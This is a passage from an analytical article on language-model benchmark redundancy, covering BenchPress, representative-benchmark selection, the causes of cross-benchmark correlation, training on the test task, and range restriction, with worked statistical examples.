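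The MMLU result is the most favourable case for using a single representative, and also the least surprising. The subjects share a format, a prompt and a leaderboard, and the models range from very weak to strong, which raises the correlations. The result is good evidence that one MMLU subject can stand in for most of the others, but it is little evidence on whether one benchmark can stand in for several separately designed ones. The pooled leaderboards are a better guide to that.

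Facility location chose the same five MMLU subjects in all 50 splits. Professional psychology was the best representative of 27 other subjects, a catch-all subject called miscellaneous of 21, and elementary mathematics of four. College mathematics and abstract algebra each represented only itself. This grouping would be hard to guess from the subject names. Of the five, only abstract algebra is also in HELM Lite, but Stanford probably lost little by choosing differently, because five subjects picked at random reach 0.890.

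The selection method matters more when the evaluator can run only one benchmark. On MTEB, facility location's first pick beat a random benchmark by 0.157, but with five benchmarks its lead shrank to 0.023, which could be chance. With a single pick on the pooled leaderboards, the explained-variance rule reached 0.490, usually by choosing MMLU's astronomy subject, while facility location reached only 0.317. Facility location adds up plain correlations, so many weak ones can outweigh a few strong ones. When Smola squared the correlations first, facility location made the same pick as explained variance and also reached 0.490. The original gap wasn't statistically significant, but squaring takes no extra effort and seems safer for choosing a single representative.

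When more benchmarks are picked, explained variance and facility location perform practically equally. Explained variance was significantly ahead in six of 32 comparisons on 11 matrices, by at most 0.005. Smola recommends facility location because it needs little more than pairwise correlations and shows which benchmarks each pick represents.

Both objectives need enough past models to estimate the correlations. When Smola used only a tenth of the models to choose five benchmarks, $R^2$ on the pooled leaderboards fell from 0.614 to 0.137, no better than random selection. On MMLU, where a tenth is still more than 500 models, $R^2$ barely changed.

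Counting benchmarks also ignores their size. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, and a limit of 1 percent of all the questions allows only 140, enough for one small subject. When Smola took size into account from the start, the selected subject reached an $R^2$ of 0.836. Taking the first subject on the original list that fit the limit gave 0.373, worse than the 0.707 from a random choice among subjects that were small enough. The early picks on that list are large subjects, so the first one that fit was presumably a late pick that represents the other subjects poorly.

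### Later models, new families and new kinds of benchmark

Setting aside models at random is an easy test, because a closely related model usually remains among the rest. In practice, evaluators choose representative benchmarks using old models and apply them to new ones. Smola simulated this by choosing five benchmarks using the 30 models in HELM Lite's first release, then predicting the remaining scores of the 61 models added later. $R^2$ was 0.718, slightly above the 0.694 from random splits of the same size. On the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, benchmarks chosen using models submitted before 2025 reached an $R^2$ of 0.736 on later models.

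These figures overstate how well the five benchmarks predict the others. They measure errors against the old models' average, so a prediction can score well just by reflecting that the new models are better overall. When errors are measured against the new models' own average instead, $R^2$ on HELM Lite falls to 0.371, compared with about 0.68 for random splits. On Epoch AI's benchmark data, with a cutoff of January 2025, it falls from 0.635 to −0.963, which means the squared errors were almost twice what they would have been if every new model had been assigned the new models' average. The five benchmarks showed that the new models were stronger, but did not help distinguish between them on the other benchmarks.

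Smola also held out whole families of related models. This lowered $R^2$ by only 0.02 on MMLU, but the average fell from 0.767 to 0.621 on MTEB and from 0.719 to 0.382 on HELM Lite. Among MTEB's families, $R^2$ ranged from 0.318 for Jina AI's models to 0.868 for Minish Lab's. Leaving out a family hardly changed which benchmarks facility location chose on these suites, so the drop comes mainly from the held-out models, whose scores don't follow the pattern of the other families.

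The third change is a new kind of benchmark, which Smola simulated by removing one group of related benchmarks at a time, choosing five representatives from the rest without looking at the removed group, and then predicting the group's scores. On MTEB and the pooled leaderboards, the carefully chosen representatives did no better than random ones. The selection improved on MTEB when the objective counted the removed benchmarks as targets, even though it still couldn't choose any of them. How well representatives predict other benchmarks therefore depends on the targets used to choose them, so an evaluator who wants to cover a new ability needs some models' scores on a test of that ability before choosing.

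### Five benchmarks for 133

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) are more optimistic in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly from developers' own announcements and reports, and built a predictor called BenchPress. They conclude that the matrix of scores, which is 23.3 percent full, is effectively rank 2, meaning that two numbers per model largely determine its scores on all the benchmarks.

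In a rank-2 matrix, each model has two numbers and each benchmark has two matching weights. A model's score on a benchmark, relative to that benchmark's average, is the sum of each number times its matching weight. The first number in this matrix tracks general capability and agrees closely with a simple average of each model's scores (a rho of 0.89). The second separates models that do relatively well on coding and long documents from those that do relatively well on competition mathematics and web search.

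The main evidence for rank 2 is that two numbers per model predicted hidden scores best, and adding more made the predictions worse. This partly reflects the amount of data, since a third ability could exist but be too hard to estimate from so sparse a matrix. Weaker evidence is that two factors explained over 90 percent of the variance in blocks of the matrix with no missing scores. These blocks were small, such as 13 benchmarks on six models or four benchmarks on 42 models.

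BenchPress first converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 percent is larger than a rise from 50 to 60, which compensates for scores bunching near 100 percent. It then rescales the benchmarks to have equal spread, fits an overall level for each model plus the two-number correction, and converts the predictions back to percentages. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average.

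One way to choose which benchmarks to run is to add them one at a time, always picking the one that most reduces the error over the whole matrix of scores. The first five picked this way were GPQA Diamond (science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). With these five, the median error was 3.93 points. With a cheaper set of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, a coding test and two mathematics tests, it was 4.55 points.

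The median error of 3.93 is lower than a user should expect, for two reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same scores on which they measured the error, and they say the figure isn't an estimate for new data. They also counted the scores on those five benchmarks as predictions with zero error. With 84 models, the five benchmarks could supply up to 420 of the 2,604 scores. If they supplied all 420, the reported median would be about the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores BenchPress had to predict.

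Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that the typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its best single predictor among the others. But each best predictor is chosen from many correlations, some of them computed on only five models, and the highest of many noisy numbers is usually too high. They give the example of GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web research. The two correlate at 0.99 on five leading models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against drawing conclusions from that correlation.

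#### Rankings

In the ranking test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos again had BenchPress predict hidden scores, then checked whether the predictions put pairs of models on the same benchmark in the right order. The order was right for 83.8 percent of pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.68, and for 92.1 percent of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. About a quarter of the pairs were closer than that, and the two percentages imply an accuracy of roughly 56 percent for them, only slightly better than chance. The predicted top tenth of each leaderboard contained 72.4 percent of the models that belonged there, which is accurate enough for drawing up a shortlist but not for picking the best model from it.

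With only GPQA Diamond revealed, BenchPress ordered 78.9 percent of pairs correctly, again counting only pairs at least five points apart. Five benchmarks chosen for this purpose raised the share to 86.3 percent, and ten raised it to 88.9 percent. So the first benchmark provides most of the ordering, but even with ten, BenchPress gets about one in nine of these pairs wrong.

#### New releases

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each model, they trained BenchPress only on earlier models, gave it a few randomly chosen scores of the new model and used it to predict the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

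Most of the improvement from five revealed scores to ten is probably an artefact, because revealed scores again count as zero error. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores in the matrix, so revealing ten makes almost half of its errors zero, and its median error drops to 0.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so the zeros matter much less, and its error with ten revealed is still 5.7 points. This problem barely affects the result for a single revealed score, which is an error of 9.2 points. That is close to the error of roughly 10 points from guessing each benchmark's average in the earlier test, though the comparison is rough because that test used other models. One score picked at random therefore appears to help little in predicting a new model's exact scores on other benchmarks, though a well-chosen one should do better.

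#### When to trust a prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible influences on prediction error, and eight held up under both of their error measures. A benchmark is easier to predict when its scores vary little between models, when many models have taken it, and when another benchmark in the matrix correlates with it at 0.85 or more. A model is easier to predict when it is a reasoning model, has high scores, has many known scores, and has a close peer in the matrix. Predictions for new models also improve when the training data includes recent models.

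Removing all benchmarks in the target's category, such as every other mathematics test, had no detectable effect on the prediction error. This fits Epoch AI's finding that benchmarks correlate almost as strongly across categories as within them, though it doesn't prove that the effect is zero. An evaluator who runs one benchmark per subject is therefore relying on groupings that barely show up in the scores.

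Zeng and Papailiopoulos used signals like these, along with how much several prediction methods disagree, to build a reliability score for each prediction. The 20% of predictions with the highest reliability scores had a median error of 1.83 points. BenchPress seems most useful when an evaluator skips the benchmarks with reliable predictions and runs the rest.

### Why Smola's result on BenchPress data looks so different

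Smola used an earlier version of the same collection, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and found that no way of choosing benchmarks was significantly better than choosing at random. Five benchmarks selected by facility location had an $R^2$ of 0.053, so they explained almost none of the variance. This seems at first to conflict with a median error of 3.93 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose benchmarks by how much they reduce the prediction error. As Smola points out, this becomes the explained-variance rule when the predictor is linear, so the selection rule isn't the cause.

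Much of the difference probably comes from how error is measured. A median ignores how large the worst errors are, while $R^2$ squares every error, so a few large ones can dominate it. Suppose five models score 78, 80, 82, 84 and 26 on a benchmark, and someone predicts 80 for all of them. The errors are 2, 0, 2, 4 and 54 points. The median error is only 2 points, yet $R^2$ is −0.2, and the prediction doesn't distinguish between the models at all. Similarly, when Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied BenchPress to a matrix of real scores built from HELM, its median error was 2.87 points, but predicting each benchmark's median score for every model gave a median error of 4.12.

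How well the chosen benchmarks predict the rest also depends on the predictor and the data. Smola's method relies on correlations between benchmarks, and the early matrix has too few models with scores in common to estimate them well. According to the estimated correlations, the five benchmarks chosen by explained variance should have reached an $R^2$ of 0.756, but they reached −0.085. A simpler way of estimating the correlations raised that to 0.301, and raised the $R^2$ for random selection to 0.230. The later matrix has nearly twice as many scores, and BenchPress fits only a few numbers for each model and each benchmark instead of a separate correlation for every pair of benchmarks.

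Finally, Smola chose the benchmarks without using the models to be predicted, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose theirs using the full matrix. They report that their selections clearly beat random ones at every size, but many of the 133 benchmarks have scores for only a few models, so a random selection often provides no information about a given model. Smola's comparison is also very imprecise. The 95 percent interval for facility location's lead over random selection runs from −0.345 to +0.211, so a useful advantage remains possible. The two studies are compatible if a few benchmarks usually predict a model's scores to within several points, but are sometimes far off and don't reliably capture how it differs from other models.

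### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

Evaluators can save money by running fewer benchmarks or fewer questions from each benchmark. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats both as the same problem of predicting scores from the available answers of earlier models. Using fewer questions has been tested more rigorously than using fewer benchmarks. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method takes a new model's answers to some of a benchmark's questions and predicts its score on the whole benchmark.

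Careful selection of questions was mostly unnecessary, since drawing questions at random and fitting a regression to predict the missing answers beat most of the more elaborate methods. All the methods depended on the new model being similar to earlier ones. When the new model was more accurate than any before it, none of them consistently beat the simplest estimate, the model's average on a random sample of questions. Zhang and colleagues designed a method that consistently beat this average, but only modestly, and they conclude that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed".

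They didn't test whether one benchmark predicts another, so the result may not apply there. But the studies that did test this show the same weakness. BenchPress is less accurate for models without a close peer, and Smola's predictions on Epoch AI's data failed where the new models scored far above the old ones.

Using a representative benchmark is in one respect riskier than sampling questions from the target benchmark. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the target score however unusual the model is, and with 100 questions marked right or wrong, the evaluator knows in advance that the standard error is at most 5 points. A score on a different benchmark predicts the target score only if the new model follows the pattern of earlier models, and the evaluator can't tell from that score alone whether it does. For a model that may be stronger than any in the score matrix, running 100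 random questions from each of several benchmarks is therefore often a better use of a small budget than running one benchmark in full.

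## Why two benchmarks can rank models alike for different reasons

A correlation in a score matrix describes the models already in it. Whether the agreement will hold for the next model depends on its cause, and at least six causes can produce it:

- The benchmarks test the same skill. OlympiadBench and OmniMath both contain olympiad-level mathematics, so a model that improves on one should improve on the other.
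- Some models are stronger than others at nearly everything, usually because they are larger, newer or trained with more computing power. Even a chemistry test and a law test will then agree.
- The questions have the same format. Choosing among four options and replying with a single letter is partly a skill of its own, and a model that lacks it loses points on every multiple-choice benchmark.
- The questions come from the same source. MMLU-Pro, for instance, kept many of MMLU's questions.
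- The same automatic judge marks both. If two chat benchmarks use the same language model as grader and it favours long answers, long-winded models will move up on both.
- Developers prepared their models for both tests in a similar way, for example by adding exam questions to the training data.

When two benchmarks rank models alike, their agreement is evidence about a particular skill only if both measure that skill. Agreement that reflects general ability is enough to roughly predict a new model's result on one benchmark from its result on the other, provided the new model isn't much more specialised than the earlier ones. Agreement that comes from a shared format, source or judge is weak evidence about any skill.

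### The same correlation from two causes

Take a mathematics benchmark $X$ and a law benchmark $Y$, on a scale where the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Each score is 0.9 times the model's general strength $G$ plus 0.436 times a specific skill, $M$ for mathematics or $L$ for law:

$$X = 0.9\,G + 0.436\,M \qquad\qquad Y = 0.9\,G + 0.436\,L$$

$G$, $M$ and $L$ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, so each score has a variance of $0.81 + 0.19 = 1$. The two scores have only $G$ in common, so their correlation is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, higher than the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found for well-known benchmarks.

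Among models with the same $G$, mathematics scores differ only because of $M$ and law scores only because of $L$, so the two scores are uncorrelated. If a developer raises a model's $M$ by two standard deviations, its mathematics score $X$ rises by 0.87 standard deviations and its law score $Y$ doesn't change. An evaluator who predicts law scores from mathematics scores using past models would expect $Y$ to rise by $0.81 \times 0.87 = 0.71$ standard deviations. If law scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the evaluator would wrongly credit the model with a gain of almost 11 points in law.

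Suppose instead that both benchmarks test legal reasoning, with a weight of 0.9, and that the rest of each score is noise. The correlation is again 0.81, but better legal reasoning would raise both scores, and the scores would still correlate among models of equal general strength. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two sets of scores alone. Researchers have tried to find out using other benchmarks with different subjects and formats, separate measures of general strength, and experiments that train the models further.

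### Subject and format

Psychologists have long had the same problem with personality tests. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and comparing all the correlations to separate the effects of the traits from those of the methods. Two measurements of the same trait by different methods, such as people's own reports of how sociable they are and their friends' ratings, should agree well, and better than measurements of two different traits by the same method. If friends' ratings of sociability agree more closely with their ratings of honesty than with people's own reports of sociability, the friends' ratings may mostly reflect how much they like the person.

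A benchmark's trait is the skill it is meant to test, and its method includes the format, the source of the questions, the prompt and the scoring rule. Checking MMLU's history questions this way would mean comparing them with history questions from another source in another format, and with MMLU's own chemistry questions.

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that model rankings on MMLU history agree more closely with those on MMLU chemistry than with those on another history benchmark. The researchers tested 32 models on 89 benchmarks, counting most MMLU subjects and BBH tasks as separate benchmarks, and computed Spearman's rho for each pair. Correlations were high for almost all pairs, but they were significantly higher, at around 0.8, between benchmarks from the same family or with the same question format.

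That example is weaker than it sounds because Wu and colleagues give no figure for it, and the only history tests in their list of benchmarks belong to MMLU. Their broader comparison can't separate the effect of benchmark family from that of question format, because the multiple-choice group consists of MMLU subjects and the true-or-false group consists of six BBH tasks. MMLU also mostly tests academic knowledge, while BBH mostly tests reasoning and language, so some of the higher agreement within families could come from shared skills.

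There is also evidence that family matters little once scores are averaged over many tasks. Sha and Zhao found that BBH and MMLU-Pro rank models almost identically, even though they have different sources and partly different formats.

Method effects can also make two tests of the same skill disagree. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test whether a model can rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify who carried out a cyberattack. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares their rankings of the same ten models and reports a Kendall's tau of only 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. At a tau of 0.29, the benchmarks order about one in three pairs of models differently. The benchmarks also use incompatible rules for extracting answers from replies, accepting alternative names and awarding points. The paper doesn't prove that these rules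 cause the disagreement, and ten models is a small sample, but choosing one benchmark over the other to represent vulnerability rating could change the ranking considerably. In the same study, a single component explained 95 percent of the variance in accuracy, which is compatible with the disagreement because models with similar scores can change places without much effect on the variance.

### Benchmark signatures

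Wu and colleagues sought to measure overlap independently of format by using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. For a single token (a word or part of a word), perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity suggests the model has seen similar text in training. A benchmark's signature is a small set of tokens, each with the text before it, on which the models' perplexities predict their scores on that benchmark.

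To find signatures, Wu and colleagues took text from RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, code, books and papers, and gave each token up to 30 preceding words as context. They computed the perplexity of about 16.9 million tokens for each of the 32 models. (They describe these as one in fifty of 8.45 billion candidates, which would be 169 million. A pool of 845 million would fit both the sampling rate and the size of the corpus, which has a billion tokens.)

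For each benchmark, they then correlated every token's 32 perplexities with the models' 32 scores, using a rank measure similar to Kendall's tau. They kept the 1 percent of tokens with the most positive correlations and the 1 percent with the most negative, about 340,000 in total. From these they built a linear regression to predict the benchmark's scores, adding the token that helped most at each step and stopping when another would improve the fit too little to justify the extra complexity. A signature typically has about 30 tokens.

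To compare two signatures, Wu and colleagues rescale each model's perplexities to a mean of zero and equal spread, average them over the tokens in each signature, and compute Spearman's rho between the two lists of 32 averages. The resulting overlaps are far lower than the correlations between scores, averaging 0.285 for benchmarks with the same intended function and 0.105 for those with different functions. Mathematics and logic overlap at 0.21, while coding is the most isolated function. Humanities benchmarks overlap less with one another than with benchmarks in other categories, which they attribute to the variety of countries and cultures covered. Benchmarks in the same family or format no longer show higher agreement.

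If signatures measure real overlap, most agreement between benchmarks is due to something other than shared skills, but the method has serious weaknesses. A regression with 30 tokens and a constant has 31 adjustable numbers for only 32 scores, so it would fit almost perfectly with any tokens. The huge number of candidate tokens also makes strong correlations likely by chance. The best of 16.9 million columns of random numbers would have a correlation of nearly 0.8 with any 32 scores.

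Wu and colleagues tested their regressions on models left out of the fitting. On 27 BBH tasks, the average error was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for predicting the mean score of the other models. So the tokens carry some information, but they would also beat the mean if they only tracked general strength. When Wu and colleagues used one task's signature to predict scores on other tasks, the average error was 22.3 points. They take this as evidence that each signature is specific to its task, but a regression that fits chance patterns would also do badly on tasks it wasn't built for.

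Comparing the overlap between signatures with the correlation between scores is also questionable. Rescaling perplexities within each model removes differences in overall level between models, which account for much of the correlation between scores, so some of the drop from about 0.8 comes from the calculation itself. A fairer comparison would subtract each model's average from its benchmark scores too. Averaging over a signature can also combine tokens that stronger models predict better with tokens they predict worse, and these effects partly cancel out.

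No independent measure of true overlap exists to check signatures against. Wu and colleagues regard the disappearance of the family effect as a sign that signatures are accurate, but random numbers would show no family effect either. When they used a different collection of text, the pattern of overlaps among BBH tasks was similar, with a correlation of 0.895 between the two sets of results. The pattern is therefore stable for these 32 models, but this doesn't show what it measures. A better test would be to train models on text like one benchmark's signature and see which scores improve.

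### Taking out general strength

A more direct approach is to measure general strength separately and calculate how well two benchmarks agree once it is held constant. The partial correlation does this:

$$r_{XY\cdot G} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XG}\,r_{YG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XG}^2)(1-r_{YG}^2)}}$$

In the example with mathematics and law, each benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with $G$, so the partial correlation is $(0.81-0.81)/0.19 = 0$. Nobody can observe $G$, so researchers use a proxy, usually a combination of other benchmarks. Small errors in the proxy can change the partial correlation a great deal. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with $G$, its correlation with each benchmark falls to 0.81, and the partial correlation becomes $(0.81-0.656)/0.344 = 0.45$. The two benchmarks would then seem to share a specific skill even though they don't.

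*Safetywashing* (2024) applies a simpler check to AI safety benchmarks by correlating scores on dozens of benchmarks meant to measure safety with models' general capability and training compute. Many of the correlations with capability are high, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark invalid, since some kinds of safety may improve as models become more capable. But a higher score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of any safety work beyond the gain in capability. The paper also warns that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

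The later *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* goes further by removing general ability and correlating what remains. It covers 51 models and 12 benchmarks of spatial reasoning and other skills that robots need. As a proxy for general ability, it uses nine benchmarks that don't test physical or spatial understanding, such as reading documents, answering graduate-level science questions and understanding videos. The first principal component of these nine correlates with that of the 12 physical benchmarks at a rho of 0.95, so the main difference between models on the physical benchmarks is almost the same as on the general ones.

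The audit then predicted each physical benchmark from the proxy and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 of 66 to 6. The table shows the change for six pairs.

| Pair of benchmarks | Original rho | Rho between residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.860 | 0.801 |
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.876 | 0.784 |
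| ERQA and MindCube | 0.656 | 0.613 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.729 | 0.197 |
| ERQA and CV-Bench | 0.725 | 0.243 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.002 | −0.363 |

ERQA, which tests planning and reasoning for robots, had about equal raw correlations with EmbSpatial, CV-Bench and MindCube. Only its correlation with MindCube, where a model must combine several views of a scene, remained after controlling for general ability. Grouping benchmarks by raw correlation would have put ERQA with EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, although it shares little with them beyond general ability.

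The audit attributes about half of the agreement to general ability, but the true share may be higher. The average of 0.250 ignores minus signs, so even unrelated columns of 51 scores would average about 0.11. The proxy for general ability is also imperfect, partly because many models lacked scores on some of the nine general benchmarks and the audit used estimates instead. The results for the three strongest pairs are more reliable. Their correlations were between 0.66 and 0.84 when the audit used only the 32 models with at least four of the general scores and estimated no missing ones.

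According to the audit, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench still agree because they measure the same specific ability, pointing to a place in an image. They are also the only two of the 12 benchmarks that require image coordinates as an answer, while the other ten are multiple-choice. A model that can't give coordinates properly would do badly on both however well it understands the picture, and the lowest scores on the two are 7.6 and 0.3 percent. Adjusting for general strength can't separate pointing skill from the answer format. Format is less likely to explain the agreement between EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, because the eight other multiple-choice benchmarks don't agree with them nearly as well.

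### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how much their training resembled a given test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such training "training on the test task". A developer might include many multiple-choice exam questions in the training data. Unlike contamination, this doesn't involve the benchmark's own questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it misconduct. But it can make one family of models look better than another that is just as capable.

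A research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems corrects for differences in preparation by training every model on the same task-related data before testing it. The institute reports that older and newer models then improved with scale in the same way on MMLU. The newer models' advantage at a given scale had come from better preparation.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) studied how preparing models equally affects the agreement between benchmarks. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, by adjusting a small set of parameters over five passes through the training examples. For each copy, they tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best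 on separate validation questions, and ran it on the benchmark's test questions.

After this training, the average Kendall's tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two typical benchmarks ordered about one pair of models in eight differently, down from one in four. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest changes came from benchmarks that had looked like outliers. NQ-Open, where models answer factual questions in their own words, went from an average tau of 0.23 with the other benchmarks to 0.74. On NQ-Open, Qwen1.5-14B rose from about 50th of the 61 models, below a Pythia model with about a thirtieth as many parameters, to about 14th.

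The results show that unequal preparation can hide agreement between benchmarks, but not that benchmarks with similar rankings test the same skill. After equal training, the rank correlation (tau) between mathematics and medical benchmarks was 0.77, only slightly lower than the 0.80 between the two medical ones. The share of variance on the first principal component rose from 70 to 86 percent, and models whose original training used more computing power tended to score higher on that component. Equal preparation seems to remove differences in specific experience, so that the rankings mostly reflect general strength.

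Zhang and colleagues call the extra variety in ordinary rankings artificial, which is convincing when a model loses points because it doesn't know what form the answer should take. But a model that scores well on mathematics because its developer trained it on a lot of mathematics may really be better at mathematics for someone who uses it as it is. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples can teach both the form of the answer and the subject, so the study doesn't show how much of the change is due to each. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks that behaved oddly in training, for example because over a fifth of the models didn't improve, so agreement between rankings may be somewhat lower in general than they found.

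In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) first train a model by reinforcement learning on only one question with a known answer. They then train it on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding each response that matches the model's most common answer. After this training, the correlation between scores on GSM8K, where the model must work out a number, and MathQA, which is multiple-choice, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. One solved problem can't teach much mathematics, so the original disagreement was probably mostly about format, as one would expect from a method effect between two tests of the same skill.

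Such effects can be large. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a published score of 0.6 percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, before any training in reasoning, while a version trained for reasoning scored 50.0 percent. After Wang and Heckel's procedure, the two scored 40.5 and 46.3 percent. Training on the test questions could in principle inflate these results, but when Wang and Heckel trained various models on half of MATH500, the models scored almost the same on the other half.

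Even when every model gets the same preparation before a test, their ranking may depend on the training data that the evaluator chooses. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points.

### One ability or many overlapping processes

We have so far treated general strength as a single quantity, $G$, but a dominant general factor doesn't require a single ability. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed that one general intelligence explains the pattern. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without a general intelligence if each test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them.

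Suppose there are 100 independent, equally important processes, and each test uses a random 81 of them. Two tests then share about 66 processes on average, and their correlation is $65.6/81 = 0.81$, the same as in the example with mathematics and law. With five such tests, the first principal component would explain about 85 percent of the variance and look like a powerful general ability, even though the model contains only 100 separate processes.

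For language models, the processes might include reading the question, recalling facts, doing arithmetic and giving the answer in the right form. Some evidence for shared processes comes from comparing results on individual questions. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that models' results on different questions within a benchmark are more alike than chance would explain. Similarities in the questions' meaning explained part of this, but Ailem and colleagues think common points of failure are the more likely cause. For example, a model that handles negation badly could get two questions on unrelated topics wrong because both use negation.

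Krakauer applies the debate between Spearman and Thomson to AI benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from the scores on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Progress over time therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but most of it remains when models are compared with others from the same period.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the residuals had an average correlation of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialisation, where gains in one kind of task come at the expense of another. But the calculation would produce nearly the same number without that trade-off. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the first component, so removing it makes each model's five residuals add up to about zero, and a positive residual on one benchmark requires negative ones elsewhere.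 Five variables with equal variance that always add up to zero have an average pairwise correlation of exactly −0.25. This problem is one reason to estimate general strength from other benchmarks, as the physical-AI audit did.

To decide between one ability and many processes, Krakauer checked whether the same benchmarks stay grouped together in different periods. The residuals of MATH and GPQA correlated at 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but at 0.13 among models from the following six months. Other relationships stayed about the same, and Krakauer calls the result mixed. However, the grouping may not have changed, because each period has only seven models and the 95 percent interval around 0.13 therefore runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.8.

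Training experiments could distinguish these explanations better than more correlations could. If general strength and a separate mathematical skill determine the scores, training only the mathematical skill will leave the law score unchanged. In Thomson's model, improving all 81 processes behind one test would raise the score on a second test by about 81 percent as much, because the second test uses 66 of them. Researchers could check for this effect by fine-tuning models on one benchmark and testing them on the others. Zhang and colleagues had 1,464 fine-tuned models they could have used for this, but they tested each one only on the benchmark it was trained for.

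## How the choice of models changes the correlation

Two benchmarks can correlate strongly across one set of models and weakly across another. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. METR's Time Horizons has results for both, so it will rank many pairs of models in the same order as any benchmark with a similar span, whatever the two measure. Epoch AI expects the effect to be strongest where results are sparse, because a few models released years apart can then make up most of the comparison. Fiction.liveBench covers only recent models, so if it correlates less with other benchmarks than Time Horizons does, that alone doesn't show that it tests a more distinctive ability.

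### Range restriction

Psychologists use the term "range restriction" for the fall in a correlation when the cases are similar. It often occurs in admissions, because a university can check how well an entrance exam predicts grades only for the applicants it admitted, who all did fairly well on the exam.

The size of the fall follows from a little algebra. Rescale two benchmarks, $X$ and $Y$, so that each has a standard deviation of 1 across the full set of models. If they correlate at $r$, each model's $Y$ score is $rX$ plus some scatter with a variance of $1-r^2$. Now keep only a group of models with similar $X$ scores, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of $X$ in that group divided by its standard deviation in the full set. Within the group, $X$ accounts for $r^2u^2$ of the variance in $Y$ instead of $r^2$, while the scatter is as large as before. The correlation in the group is therefore

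$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

BBH and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96 on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. For a group of models with a quarter of the full spread, the formula gives a correlation of $0.24/\sqrt{0.0784+0.0576} = 0.65$. If both benchmarks have a standard deviation of 15 points in the full set, the scatter around the predicted scores is 4.2 points in both the full set and the group, but the standard deviation of the scores that one benchmark predicts for the other falls from 14.4 points to 3.6. The middle third of a normal distribution has about a quarter of the full spread, so this isn't an extreme case.

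For normally distributed scores, Kendall's tau equals $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$, so the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order differently is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. The table applies both formulas to a correlation of 0.96 and to one of 0.73, Epoch AI's median for well-known benchmarks. (Epoch AI's figure is a rank correlation, so the last two columns are approximate.)

| Spread compared with the full set ($u$) | Correlation, starting from 0.96 | Pairs ordered differently | Correlation, starting from 0.73 | Pairs ordered differently |
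|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 9% | 0.73 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 17% | 0.47 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 27% | 0.26 | 42% |

Within the narrowest group of models, two benchmarks that look interchangeable on a whole leaderboard would disagree about which model is better in more than a quarter of model pairs. Two typical benchmarks would disagree on 42 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings.

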